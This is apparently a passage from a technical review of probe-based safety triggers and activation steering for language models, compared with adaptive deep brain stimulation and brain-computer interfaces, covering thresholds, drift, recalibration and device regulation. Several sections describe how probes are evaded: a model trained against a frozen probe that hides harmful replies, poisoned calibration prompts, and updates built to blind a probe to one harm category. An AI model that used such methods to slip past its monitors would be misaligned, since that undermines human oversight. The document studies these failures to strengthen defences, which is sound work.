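Kramár and colleagues set each probe's threshold using a weighted sum of errors, with weights of 50 for false triggers on ordinary requests, 5 for misses, and 2 for false triggers on harmless security questions. They first gave misses a weight of 1, but raised it because the probes missed too many attacks. Their results for both weights are a rare record of how the choice of threshold trades misses against false triggers.

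| Rolling attention probe, error rate (%) | Misses weighted 1 | Misses weighted 5 |
|---|---|---|
| False triggers: ordinary short requests | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| False triggers: harmless security questions | 2.0 | 6.7 |
| Misses: short attacks | 16.7 | 8.6 |
| Misses: long attacks | 10.0 | 3.0 |
| Misses: attacks over several turns | 39.4 | 26.3 |

In a million requests that include 100 short attacks, the heavier weight catches about 8 more attacks and adds about 4,900 false triggers, or roughly 600 for each extra attack caught.

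The weights of 50 for false triggers and 5 for misses apply to rates, not to numbers of requests, so one percentage point of false triggers counts the same as ten points of misses. When attacks are rare, a single miss therefore counts far more than a single false trigger. If 1 request in 10,000 is an attack, the weights equate about 10,000 false triggers per million requests with 10 missed attacks, or 1,000 false triggers per miss. If attacks were ten times as common, the same weights would equate one miss with only 100 false triggers. A developer who copies the weights to a product with different traffic is therefore making a different value judgement, perhaps without noticing.

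Even at 1,000 to 1, the trigger is much better than a fixed edit of the same strength. At the rolling attention probe's error rates, the fixed edit would be better only if preventing one harm were worth more than about 116,000 unnecessary edits.

### Referring uncertain cases to a larger model

A developer can reduce both kinds of error with a cascade, which sends the difficult cases to a larger model. The probe has two thresholds. The system allows requests that score below the lower one, treats those above the upper one as attacks, and has the larger model judge the rest.

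When Kramár and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the larger model, the best cascade referred about 8% of cases to it, although the figure in an appendix to the paper is about 3%. The cascade had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone, and cost roughly a fiftieth as much as sending everything to Flash. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the error bars are wide. The cascade would probably refer a smaller share of ordinary traffic, where fewer requests are borderline.

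A second check can greatly reduce false triggers if its errors are independent of the first check's, but in practice the errors overlap. Suppose two independent checks each catch 95% of attacks and fire on 1% of harmless requests, and the system acts only if both fire. Out of a million requests that include 100 attacks, it would catch about 90 attacks and have about 100 false triggers, so nearly half of its triggers would be right. However, Flash wrongly flagged 14% of the harmless security questions, twice as many as the rolling attention probe did, so it is least reliable on the sort of request that a cascade is likely to refer to it.

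The second check also takes time. The system has to hold back the reply until the larger model has answered, or start the reply without the edit. That delay is reasonable for one check per prompt, but a trigger that reads every token could not call a larger model each time.

### One threshold for different subjects

Unfamiliar subjects, like long inputs, can make a probe much less accurate. *ALTSTEER* compares three triggers on subjects that were not used to build them. The first is CAST's trigger. The second, Latent Guard, checks whether a prompt is closer to typical harmful prompts or to typical harmless ones. The third, ALTSTEER's own, measures how far the last token's activation points towards refusal at each layer, and fires if the average over all layers is above zero. It therefore measures the model's inclination to refuse rather than the harmfulness of the request.

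On Llama-3.1-8B, CAST's trigger fired on many harmless mathematics problems, while Latent Guard missed many harmful prompts. CAST's false triggers cut accuracy in school mathematics from 74.6% to 0.4% on Llama and from 82.9% to 1.1% on Qwen2.5-7B. Sheng and colleagues had found the same failure. With ALTSTEER, accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of the original on both models.

The ALTSTEER researchers also varied their trigger's threshold. Recall is the share of harmful prompts that the trigger catches, and precision is the share of its firings that are on harmful prompts.

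| Threshold | Llama: recall | Llama: precision | Qwen: recall | Qwen: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 96.7% | 64.7% | 96.7% | 41.1% |
| 0 | 76.5% | 95.9% | 80.6% | 98.9% |
| 0.1 | 67.4% | 100% | 59.3% | 99.9% |
| 0.2 | 56.3% | 100% | 1.0% | 100% |

On Qwen, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.2 reduced the share of harmful prompts the trigger caught from four-fifths to almost none. The choice of layer can matter as much. When the trigger used only the layer that ALTSTEER edits, it caught 90% of harmful prompts on Llama with a precision of 74%, but on Qwen it fired on almost every prompt, which made the intervention effectively fixed.

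The high precision at a threshold of 0 is also misleading, because about 39% of the test prompts were harmful. The figures for Llama imply a false-positive rate of about 2.1%. If only 1 request in 10,000 were harmful, that rate would reduce the precision from 96% to about 0.4%. The 100% precision at higher thresholds is weak evidence too, because finding no false triggers among about 2,000 harmless prompts is compatible with a false-positive rate as high as 0.15%, or 1,500 per million requests. Most of these prompts were mathematics problems, so they don't represent ordinary traffic well.

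In a smaller test, each harmful request followed a harmless question on a related topic and the model's answer. ALTSTEER's trigger then fired on 89.5% of the harmful requests, down from 93%. This suggests that a little added context weakens the trigger only slightly, but the test did not cover conversations that become harmful gradually.

### Heartbeats and movement in brain recordings

Electrical activity from the heart can wrongly trigger adaptive brain stimulators. Sousa and Tinkhauser (2025), in *Being Guided by Your Brain or by Your Heart?*, describe a man whose stimulator was implanted in the left side of his chest, close to his heart. His heartbeat contaminated the recorded brain signal, producing 89 peaks a minute, and repeatedly triggered stimulation in single-threshold mode.

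The contamination caused errors in the other direction too. When the man raised his arms, the device moved farther from his heart and the signal weakened. In dual-threshold mode, the device responded by lowering the current, as if he needed less treatment.

Movement can distort the signal even more. *Diurnal modulation of subthalamic beta oscillatory power in Parkinson's disease patients* (van Rheede, Feldmann et al., 2022) reports eight recordings from four patients during everyday movements. Measured beta power averaged 255% of its resting level when patients tilted their heads and 427% when they stood up. The recordings differed enormously, so these averages don't describe a typical patient, but a reading that quadruples will cross almost any threshold.

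In the worst case, an error reinforces itself. Busch and colleagues warn that dyskinesia can produce movement artefacts that look like high beta power. The device then raises the current, which can make the dyskinesia worse. Four of their eight patients had periods of dyskinesia while clinicians were refining the settings, even though the current was following the signal as intended. In one patient, a clinic test confirmed that the apparent rise in beta power during walking was mostly artefact.

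Badly chosen thresholds caused problems even when the signal was good. At the first follow-up visit, stimulation was stuck at its upper or lower limit in 6 of 16 brain hemispheres, so in practice it was constant, and not necessarily at a good level. One patient still had symptoms while the current stayed at its minimum, because the clinicians had set the thresholds from a short recording in the clinic that didn't represent the patient's usual beta power. In another patient, the current stayed at its maximum on one side for most of the day until the clinicians roughly doubled the thresholds.

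Stimulation can also set off the detector. Ansó, Benjaber and colleagues (2022), in *Concurrent stimulation and sensing in bi-directional brain interfaces*, tested a fast controller meant to cut short individual bursts of beta activity. Each change in current caused an electrical disturbance more than ten times as large as the brain rhythm. The detector registered this as a new burst, so the controller changed the current again. This loop occurred in every patient for whom the current was switched between zero and the full dose.

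A steering system could in principle do the same. If a trigger measured how far activations pointed towards refusal, and its edit pushed them further that way, measuring again at every token might keep the edit on indefinitely. ALTSTEER avoids this by measuring before it starts steering.

### What the defences cost

Smoothing averages the signal over a longer period, so a brief artefact has less effect. The averaging window for the man with the heartbeat artefact was 0.1 seconds in single-threshold mode and 1.2 seconds in dual-threshold mode. A longer window also reduces the effect of real bursts. If a half-second burst raises beta power by 10 units, it raises a 1.2-second average by only about 4, which may not reach the threshold. Sousa and Tinkhauser say that smoothing can hide contamination from the clinician without removing it. They recommend checking for it in the faster mode by asking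 the patient to raise both arms and seeing whether the signal changes. Long-term recordings may not reveal the problem, because beta power and cardiac activity both rise during the day and fall at night.

Clinicians can also require the signal to stay above the threshold for some time before the device acts. *Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy* (Stanslaski, Summers and colleagues, 2024) reports that ADAPT-PD set this period at 1.2 to 2 seconds in dual-threshold mode to prevent false detections. Busch and colleagues raised it to 3.6 seconds for the patient whose walking disturbed the signal. The delay makes little difference if the controller takes minutes to change the current, but a fast controller would usually act too late, because the bursts it targets typically last less than a second.

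Refractory periods, during which the device ignores its detector after a change in stimulation, can break the self-triggering loop. In Ansó and colleagues' tests, a pause of 700 milliseconds or more broke the loop but left the patient without enough stimulation when the next burst arrived, which can happen within about 500 milliseconds. They settled on 550 milliseconds for one patient, which worked only with other changes, such as a stronger filter and a much narrower range of current, from 2 to 2.6 milliamps.

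Amplitude limits make each error less harmful, though they don't prevent errors. Some earlier devices could reduce the current to zero, and symptoms sometimes returned. ADAPT-PD, as Stanslaski and colleagues describe it, therefore used a lower limit at which the treatment still worked acceptably, so a miss left the patient with a weaker dose instead of none. Lowering the upper limit, as Busch and colleagues did for the patient with walking artefacts, reduces the harm from a false trigger, but it also prevents the device from giving more current when the patient needs it.

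Removing the artefact would be better than working around it, but this also takes time and can damage the signal. Silvi, D'Onofrio and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time ECG Artifact Removal for Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation*, compared four ways of removing heartbeat artefacts. Current devices update their estimate of beta power every 100 milliseconds, so the researchers required a method to finish within 50 milliseconds 99% of the time, and only two of the four did. The better of these builds an average heartbeat from the recording and subtracts it at each beat. It took about 10 milliseconds and kept beta power within 12% of its true value at realistic levels of contamination. A more aggressive method removed more of the artefact when contamination was extreme, but took over 90 milliseconds and distorted the brain signal at moderate levels. The researchers measured these times on ordinary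 computing software, but an implant has far less power available.

None of these methods deals with movement, and some signals cannot be corrected. Of the 68 patients enrolled in ADAPT-PD, 6 had no usable signal because of artefacts.

Developers of language models can use similar defences, with similar drawbacks. At about 60 milliseconds per token, a trigger that waited 3.6 seconds would let about 60 tokens through, which may be enough to reveal a password or the key step in an attack. But a chatbot, unlike an implant, can withhold its output. If the system holds back the latest 60 tokens until the trigger has had time to act, it can discard them and regenerate them with the edit on. The trigger's delay then no longer causes a miss, though the user waits a few seconds longer. For an agent, this works only if the system also holds back actions, because nobody can recall a sent email.

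## How probes and decoders drift, and what recalibration repairs

The error rates a developer measures before release apply only while the trigger's signal keeps the same relation to the underlying state. If that relation drifts, a threshold that worked at release may later fail. Researchers have measured this drift in brain-computer interfaces over months and years, and more recently in updated language models.

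### Why brain signals drift

*Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces* (Wilson, Stein and colleagues, 2025) analyses 73 sessions over five years in which a paralysed man, known as T5, used electrodes in his motor cortex to move a cursor. The paper distinguishes two kinds of drift.

One kind of drift is a shift in a neuron's average firing rate, which can happen within minutes. A linear decoder turns this into a constant error that pulls the cursor to one side. One to two weeks after fitting, the median pull was about 80% as strong as the user's maximum effort, which makes control almost impossible. The other kind is a change in which movements a neuron responds to, and this usually takes days. Decoders fitted at different times in one session differed in direction by about 41°, and those fitted one to two weeks apart by 71°.

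The two kinds of drift need different repairs. In one example, an old decoder did worse than a constant guess (R² of −0.21, where 1 is perfect), and correcting for the new average firing rates raised R² to 0.23. In another, the neurons' responses had changed, so the same correction left R² at about zero, while a newly fitted decoder reached 0.53.

The neurons that an electrode picks up can also change within days or even hours. In *Using adversarial networks to extend brain computer interface decoding accuracy over time* (2023), Ma, Rizzoglio and colleagues recorded from six monkeys for about 30 to 100 days per dataset. Fixed decoders lost accuracy on every task, sometimes substantially within a few days.

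The activity of a group of neurons may be steadier than that of its members. In one person with a spinal cord injury, *Characteristics and stability of sensorimotor activity driven by isolated-muscle group activation* found that firing at individual electrodes became less stable over hours or days, but found no differences at the network level. Alignment methods try to exploit this kind of stability by transforming new recordings to resemble the old ones, then feeding them to the unchanged decoder. They don't need to know what the user intended. Ma and colleagues compared three of these methods. A day after fitting, the best method lost 0.02 of R² relative to a decoder refitted that day, and the others 0.06 and 0.11. The losses kept growing with time under all three.

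### Measuring the decline without labels

Standard recalibration interrupts the user with a set exercise, so it would help to know when it is necessary. In daily use nobody knows where the user wants the cursor to go, which means that nobody can measure the error directly. Pun, Khoshnevis and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring instability in chronic human intracortical neural recordings*, propose a measure called MINDFUL that needs only the recordings. It compares the last 60 seconds of activity with activity from the decoder's first days, when control was good. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they separate. For two bell curves of equal width, it is

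divergence = (shift in standard deviations)² ÷ 2,

so a shift of one standard deviation scores 0.5 and a shift of two scores 2.

Pun and colleagues tested MINDFUL on two people who used fixed decoders, one for 142 days and the other for 28. For about three months, the first participant's cursor was off the target direction by 27° on average. The error then rose to 88°, about what random movement would give. The error for the second participant, T5, rose from 40° in the first three sessions to 59° in the last three. When the MINDFUL score was calculated from both the neural activity and the decoder's output, its correlation with the error was 0.93 for the first participant and 0.72 for T5. With neural activity alone, the correlations were 0.91 and 0.59.

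These correlations come from overlapping one-minute windows in only 15 and 6 sessions, so they rest on less independent evidence than the number of windows suggests. Pun and colleagues calculated the scores retrospectively and did not use them to trigger recalibration. In use, the score might rise only because the user is doing something different. A decline isn't always permanent either, since both participants had a brief recovery with the decoder unchanged.

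### Recalibrating from the user's own movements

Wilson and colleagues' method recalibrates a decoder while the person keeps using it. It uses a hidden Markov model, a statistical tool for inferring a hidden sequence from noisy observations, to infer the user's intended targets from the cursor's positions and velocities. If the cursor wobbles but keeps heading for the top right of the screen, the model infers a target there. The system then refits the decoder as if the inferred targets were known, giving more weight to those the model rates as more probable.

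T5 tested this for a month, with known targets only on the first day. The method consistently did better than both an alignment method and a fixed decoder corrected for shifts in average firing. In the second week, its predictions were 81% better correlated with the intended direction than those of the alignment method. With the fixed decoder, T5 needed 6.8 seconds to reach a target on day 14 but only 3.6 on day 28, apparently because his neural activity had moved back towards its original pattern. (Pun and colleagues' data from T5 seem to come from the same experiment.)

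One person over one month is a small test, so Wilson and colleagues also simulated two months of drift.

| Decoder in the simulation | Seconds per target on day 60 |
|---|---|
| Fixed since day 0 | 9.6 |
| Recalibrated once, on day 60, from inferred targets | 7.9 |
| Recalibrated every day from inferred targets | 1.5 |
| Recalibrated every day from known targets | 1.5 |

Daily recalibration worked because each day's drift was small, whereas two months of drift was too much to repair in one step. Daily alignment was about half as fast as recalibration from known targets, and in some sessions the cursor was uncontrollable. Alignment adds each day's mapping to all the earlier ones, so errors build up and nothing removes them. With inferred targets, the user steers the cursor back when it goes wrong, and these corrections reveal the true target. Old errors therefore shrink, provided the user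 can still reach the target eventually.

A trigger on a language model has no equivalent source of correction. Users may rephrase a request that was unnecessarily refused, but they have no reason to report a harmful request that the trigger missed.

### A year of adaptive stimulation

Adaptive brain stimulators need maintenance too. Yao, Shcherbakova and colleagues (2025), in *Full-year Open-label Tracking of Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease*, followed two men for a year after a randomised trial had established their settings. One needed 5 adjustments to the algorithm and the other 17. The strength of the control signal drifted in three of the four brain hemispheres, so the algorithm's behaviour and the amount of stimulation fluctuated. The benefit lasted in one patient and declined slightly in the other, and quality of life stayed about the same in both.

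Signal drift probably didn't prompt most of the adjustments. The reported percentages imply that only about 6 of the 22 involved the control signal or the patient's medication. The others changed the current assigned to each state, and clinicians also adjust current in continuous DBS. Without a comparison group, we can't easily tell how much of this work the adaptive design added. Yao and colleagues conclude that adaptive algorithms need continuing monitoring and that updates should become more automated.

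### Learning to use a fixed decoder

Some researchers argue instead that engineers should leave the decoder alone and let the brain adapt. In *Emergence of a Stable Cortical Map for Neuroprosthetic Control*, Ganguly and Carmena (2009) gave two monkeys fixed decoders that read 15 and 10 neurons. In the longer, 19-day experiment, accuracy rose with practice and levelled off after day 8. The monkeys eventually performed well from the first minutes of a session, as if recalling a skill. Over the last ten days or so, 14 of the 15 neurons showed no significant change in the direction they responded to. Monkeys could also learn a decoder whose weights the researchers had shuffled randomly among the neurons. If a brain can learn almost any constant mapping, frequent recalibration may do harm by changing the mapping before the brain has mastered it.

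In a commentary on the study, also titled *Emergence of a Stable Cortical Map for Neuroprosthetic Control*, Lebedev (2017) finds the evidence of learning very convincing but the neuronal explanation less so. A decoder's weights partly determine which direction a neuron appears to prefer, and the monkeys might have been pressing against their arm restraints.

The choice of neurons is a bigger limitation for the question of drift. Ganguly and Carmena deliberately used neurons whose recordings stayed stable, which removed a major cause of drift. The two people in Pun and colleagues' study had no such advantage, and their fixed decoders got worse after about three months in one case and less than two weeks in the other. Practice can apparently compensate for a decoder that is wrong in a constant way, but it is less clear that it can compensate for inputs that keep changing. Pun and colleagues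 warn that a user's attempts to correct a bad decoder may change the neural activity even more.

By contrast, a language model with frozen weights can't adapt to a probe, because it doesn't learn from one conversation to the next. Adaptation is also less necessary, because the same version given the same text computes nearly the same activations a year later. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) ran one model on two types of graphics processor and found a relative difference of at most 0.3% in a probe's false-positive rate. The input, however, can change over time.

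### Training a model against its own probe

A model adapts when a developer trains it further, but the adaptation may make a probe less accurate. A monkey moving a cursor through a brain decoder succeeds when the cursor reaches the target, so its learning makes the decoder more accurate. But if a developer trains a model to lower a probe's score, training reinforces any change that lowers the score, including one that hides the behaviour from the probe without removing it.

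*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares frozen and updated probes in training two models that comply with harmful requests. At each step, a probe scores the model's replies for harmfulness, and training adjusts the model to lower the score. With a frozen probe, the model's activations moved to the harmless side of the probe's boundary, but many replies remained harmful. Updating the probe after every step, using the current model's activations, made harmful replies much less common, and the model kept at least 95% of its usefulness. The same approach made a third model more honest.

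The retrained models rarely refused. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, which it called a "bomb dish". A newly fitted probe still detected harmfulness and dishonesty about as well as a probe on the original model. The training therefore didn't erase the information a trigger needs, but a trigger built before the training would have to be refitted to use it.

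### How a probe can drift without ranking worse

A probe can separate risky requests from harmless ones as well as before and still become much less useful at its old threshold. Suppose scores on harmless requests follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and scores on risky requests follow the same curve with a mean of 3.97. With a threshold of 2.33, the probe flags 1% of harmless requests and misses 5% of risky ones. Then an update raises every score by 1 or lowers every score by 1.

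| | Before the update | All scores 1 higher | All scores 1 lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 1% | 9% | 0.04% |
| Misses | 5% | 0.4% | 26% |
| AUROC | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

The AUROC stays the same because it only compares the scores of risky requests with those of harmless ones, and both moved together. But out of a million harmless requests, the upward shift would raise false triggers from 10,000 to about 92,000. A downward shift is worse for safety and harder to notice, since the trigger fires less often. Both shifts are the same fault as the shift in average firing rates that pulls a cursor to one side, and the remedy is similar. Moving the threshold by 1 restores the original error rates exactly.

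### Probes after routine updates

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured how well probes keep their ranking ability after model updates. He fitted linear probes to two open models with 2 and 7 billion parameters, froze the probes, and applied them after each of 12 kinds of update. Some updates quantised the model, which means storing its weights less precisely to save memory. Others fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights. In a merged update, the developer folds these weights into the model, and QLoRA adds them to a quantised model.

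| Type of update | Combinations tested | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 840 | 2% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | 43% | 14% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | 240 | 54% | 14% |

Duan's explanation is that quantisation aims to preserve what a model computes, while fine-tuning has no such constraint. How often probes degraded also depended on what they detected. AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in 57% of combinations for probes that detect personal information, compared with 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for requests that call for a refusal.

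The 2,520 combinations are less varied than they sound because they come from two models and four sets of prompts, with each probe fitted five times at each of six layers. Ordinary and merged LoRA also caused almost exactly the same probes to fail. Still, the gap between quantisation and fine-tuning appeared in both models and is too large to be an accident of this design.

Most of the loss was repairable. In a smaller check, a probe refitted to the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so the information was still there but had moved. Duan then tried a repair that needs no labels. He ran the same unlabelled prompts through both versions of a model, fitted a map A from the new activations to the old ones, and gave the result to the frozen probe:

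score = old probe (A × new activation).

This repaired all 111 combinations that needed it. The standard was lenient, requiring only that a combination recover half of its lost AUROC or get back above 0.70, but the results were often much better. Probes for personal information, the most fragile kind, returned to their original AUROC of about 0.86. This repair is easier for a language model than for a brain, because a developer can run identical inputs through the old and new versions of a model, which is impossible with a patient.

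### Frozen thresholds

How well a trigger works depends on its error rates at one threshold, which Duan's AUROC figures don't show. Shire and Kim measured these rates for 16 updates between publicly released models of up to 9 billion parameters. For each update, they fitted a probe to the old version, set its threshold so that it fired on 1% of harmless prompts, and applied both unchanged to the new version. They also tested two of the updates on a second dataset, for 18 comparisons in total. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten comparisons, fell by more than half in one, and stayed between half and double its old value in the other seven.

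| Update | False-positive rate multiplied by | Risky prompts caught, before and after | AUROC, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base model to chat model | 17 | 40%, 79% | 0.917, 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base model to chat model | 6.8 | 41%, 68% | 0.920, 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B chat model to Llama 3.1 | 2.3 | 77%, 84% | 0.981, 0.981 |
| Qwen2 7B chat model to Qwen2.5 | 1.0 | 74%, 70% | 0.979, 0.975 |
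| Mistral 7B chat model, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.06 | 74%, 37% | 0.978, 0.973 |

In the worst case, the false-trigger rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The multiples in the table are averages over many random splits of the prompts, so they differ slightly from a simple ratio. The last update halved the share of risky prompts that the probe caught. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, and none of the 18 comparisons would count as stale by Duan's criteria.

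It is uncertain how often this would happen to a deployed product. Eight of the ten large increases came from the first set of nine comparisons, which mostly went from a base model to a chat model. The second set is closer to what a deployed product goes through, because it covered newer releases of chat models and later stages of training. The rate doubled or halved in only three of its nine comparisons. But Shire and Kim also formatted the prompts differently in the two sets, so they can't attribute the difference to the kind of update.

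Fine-tuning a model for safety seems especially disruptive to the probe that serves as its safety trigger. When Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a safety dataset moved the probe's false-positive rate more than five times as far from its target, on a logarithmic scale, as a general dataset did. They suggest that safety training moves harmless prompts towards the side that the probe classifies as harmful. This finding is tentative because they did only one training run per setting.

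The two studies differ on how much ranking worsens. This may be partly because Shire and Kim used each probe's best layer, whereas Duan tested six fixed layers, including some that a developer would probably not choose. Shire and Kim also saw AUROC fall by as much as 0.11 at other layers. Their data and training differed from Duan's too, and they consider the remaining gap unexplained.

### Which repairs restore the threshold

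The simplest repair, resetting the threshold, worked best. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the updated model and set the threshold so that 1% of them scored above it. This brought the false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine comparisons of the first set. The method needs no new labels, but it doesn't guarantee the old detection rate. After the Mistral update with the largest increase in false positives, the probe caught 35% of risky prompts at the restored false-positive rate, down from 40% before the update.

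Realignment was less reliable by this standard. Shire and Kim tried two kinds of map on the 16 public updates and on their own fine-tuned models. The false-positive rate remained too high or too low by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases with the more flexible map, and in 13 of 27 with a map restricted to rotations. A developer who realigns a probe therefore still has to check its threshold.

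A developer can also use stored prompts to check whether a repair is necessary. One check compares the mean and spread of the scores on harmless prompts before and after an update to estimate how much the false-positive rate has changed. Across 156 combinations of update and layer, it flagged 92% of the damaged cases, those in which the rate had doubled or halved, and cleared 90% of the others. A check based on AUROC flagged only 2% of the damaged cases. A general test for any change in the distribution of scores, which is more similar to MINDFUL, caught 97% but cleared only 54% of the undamaged cases. Distributions often change in ways that don't affect the threshold, so a developer who recalibrated at every sign of change would do it much more often than necessary.

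Resetting a threshold has two weaknesses. The stored prompts have to resemble the harmless requests the system receives. Shire and Kim cite a concurrent study in which resetting on a different population left the rate off target. The prompts also need protection from tampering. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, the threshold sits near the tenth-highest score. If an attacker replaces ten of the prompts with harmful ones that score very high, the threshold rises above every harmless prompt, and the probe catches less than 2% of harmful requests.

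An attacker who controls the update can do subtler damage. Shire and Kim trained updates to hide a single category of harm from the probe. For one of the three categories, this worked in three of five attempts without setting off either the AUROC check or the check on harmless scores. A check using held-out, labelled harmful prompts from each category did expose the attack, but Shire and Kim added it after seeing the attack succeed.

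When a probe's ranking itself has deteriorated, a developer can refit the probe. This should take little work if the probe classifies prompts, because the old labels still apply. Whether a prompt requests malware, for example, doesn't depend on which model reads it. Refitting a probe for the model's own behaviour, such as deception, takes more work because someone has to generate and label new replies.

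### Probes that carry over between models

Another approach is to build probes that depend less on any one model's activations. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each input by its relation to a fixed set of reference examples, or anchors. They join the activations from all layers into one long vector g and measure its angle to the vector for each anchor:

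representation of x = [angle(g(x), g(anchor 1)), …, angle(g(x), g(anchor k))].

With 600 anchors, every input becomes a list of 600 angles, whatever the model's size. A probe that reads these angles can therefore be reused on a different model, as long as that model has processed the same anchors once.

The angle between an input's activation and an anchor's might survive an update, because rotating the whole space leaves it unchanged, though a constant shift can change it. Suppose the input's activation is (1, 0) and the anchor's is (1, 1), which are 45° apart. If an update rotates every activation by 90°, they become (0, 1) and (−1, 1). A standard probe that reads the first number now gets 0 instead of 1, but the angle is still 45°. If the update instead adds 1 to the second number of every original activation, they become (1, 1) and (1, 2), and the angle shrinks to about 18°.

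Bakker and Louizos' new probes kept on average at least 85% of their above-chance AUROC when moved to another model. For unsafe replies, AUROC fell from 94.9% to 86.4% on one dataset and from 87.5% to 83.6% on another. Standard probes did no better than chance when moved between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, although the two models have activations of the same length. The new probes also lost less performance than standard ones when the researchers fine-tuned two Qwen models to refuse.

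A transferred probe sometimes does barely better than chance. One that predicts whether a mathematical answer will be correct scored 52% on GPT-OSS-20B, while a probe trained on that model reached about 79%. Bakker and Louizos also found larger losses when they measured the share of cases caught at a 10% false-positive rate. A portable probe could save a developer from collecting new labels, but a trigger built on one would need the same threshold check after every update.

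### Whether steering vectors go stale

A fixed edit has no threshold to drift, but its steering vector is also fitted to one version of a model. If the direction that controls a behaviour moves, the old vector will push partly the wrong way. Several findings suggest this can happen. Duan cites work in which fine-tuning shifted the internal structures involved in refusal, and Duan's own probes lost accuracy mainly because the directions they read had moved. Bakker and Louizos cite a method for transferring edits between models that first fits a separate mapping for each pair, and Russinovich found that each model needed its own vector.

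Fine-tuning can also change how a model produces a behaviour. The models trained against updated probes were more resistant to attacks that remove a model's refusal direction, but they rarely refused even without an attack. Editing refusal has little effect on a model that avoids harm by misreading the request.

The geometry suggests that an added vector should go stale more gradually than a threshold. If the effective direction turns by an angle θ, then

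remaining push in the effective direction = strength × cos θ.

A turn of 20° leaves 94% of the push and a turn of 60° leaves half. The rest goes in directions that nobody chose and may cause side effects. A constant shift in all activations doesn't change the size or direction of the edit, because addition moves every activation by the same amount. By contrast, a shift of one standard deviation in the bell-curve example multiplied false triggers by nine. This argument doesn't cover the later layers, which may respond differently to the same push after an update.

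Edits that refer to a fixed level can go wrong when a model update shifts the projections. Activation capping keeps a projection above a set floor, such as 5. If an update raises every projection by 1 without changing the model's behaviour, the cap will allow the model to drift one unit further than the developer intended. If the update lowers them by 1, the cap will start editing replies that were fine. A closed-loop controller with a fixed target has the same problem.

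A stale vector is also harder to notice in use than a stale trigger. If a trigger suddenly fires on 15% of requests, the change will show up in its logs. A fixed edit produces no score to log, so a developer has to rerun the original behavioural tests on the new version to check whether the edit still works.

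## What safety-critical deployment requires of either design

An intervention can do well in tests and still be unfit for safety-critical use if one broken part can disable it unnoticed. Makers of medical devices that adjust treatment automatically have to plan for such failures before their products reach patients, and the rules they follow are a good checklist for interventions on language models.

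### What regulators expect of closed-loop devices

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews ventilators, insulin systems and other devices that adjust treatment according to a signal from the body. Its *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) gives nonbinding recommendations, and the agency warns that implants such as neurostimulators may need further precautions. The FDA refers manufacturers to IEC 60601-1-10, *Medical electrical equipment* (2020), an International Electrotechnical Commission standard that covers many kinds of controller, including neural networks. In the standard's introduction, the commission warns that the usual ways of validating software may not be enough to keep the risks acceptable under all conditions. Neither document applies to language models, but most of the provisions carry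 over.

The sensor often measures a stand-in for the quantity that matters. A device that gives oxygen to newborns, for example, should control the oxygen level in arterial blood, but it may have to rely on a pulse oximeter, which can be less accurate when the level is low. The FDA therefore wants manufacturers to establish how closely the stand-in tracks the real quantity in the intended patients, and to plan for interference, missing data and calibration drift. A probe's score is also a stand-in, so its developer has to check how well it tracks real risk on the inputs where an error would do the most harm. Those inputs may be rare in the test data.

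Delays can arise in the sensor, in the delivery of treatment and in the patient's response. The FDA suggests limiting the total dose over time, including the part the body has not yet responded to. An edit to a language model can also have delayed effects, through the text it helped to produce. The earlier toy example showed that corrections need to be gentler when readings are slower.

Other limits apply to the treatment itself, such as a minimum, a maximum and a maximum rate of change. An anaesthesia machine should never deliver less than 21% oxygen, about the share in ordinary air. Marks and colleagues, several of whom work for device makers, describe a further limit in the NeuroPace RNS System, an implant that stimulates the brain when it detects a possible seizure. The implant delivers at most five rounds of stimulation per event, and if the detector is still firing after that, it waits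 until the detector resets. A steering system could similarly cap the number of edited tokens. But if a probe for dangerous content were still firing at the cap, the system should probably stop the reply, because continuing without the edit would leave the danger in place.

The FDA also warns that a controller can hide a patient's decline. A device that keeps blood pressure steady by giving more and more of a drug may prevent the alarm that would have alerted a nurse. Similarly, if a user's messages pull a chatbot further from its normal behaviour each day, a closed-loop controller may keep the probe's score at its target by steering harder, and a log of scores would show nothing unusual. The log therefore needs to include the strength of the edit, and the system needs an alarm for when that strength stays at its maximum.

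Someone must also be able to override the intervention. Patients with the RNS System can suspend stimulation by holding a magnet over the implant. With a language model, who should have that control depends on what the intervention is for. If it stops the model from helping with weapons, a user who wants that help should not be able to switch it off, so control has to rest with the developer or the company running the product. If it makes the model's tone calmer in emotional conversations, there is a better case for letting the user turn it off.

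The FDA recommends testing the finished device under foreseeable worst-case conditions, including noisy or missing sensor readings. Evidence for a rule applied at one update rate may not be enough to support using it at another. If doctors in a clinical study adjusted an infusion once an hour, the manufacturer of a device that applies the same rule more often has to consider the effect of the faster updates. Similarly, tests of an edit that stays on for a whole reply provide little evidence about one that switches on and off between tokens. Even a 20-token reply has more than a million possible patterns of edited and unedited tokens, although few will occur in practice.

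| Demand | Fixed edit | Edit triggered by the prompt | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid sensor | Not needed | One accurate reading | Accurate readings throughout, including after its own edits |
| Delay | No reading to wait for | Reading must come before the reply | Limits how strongly the loop can correct |
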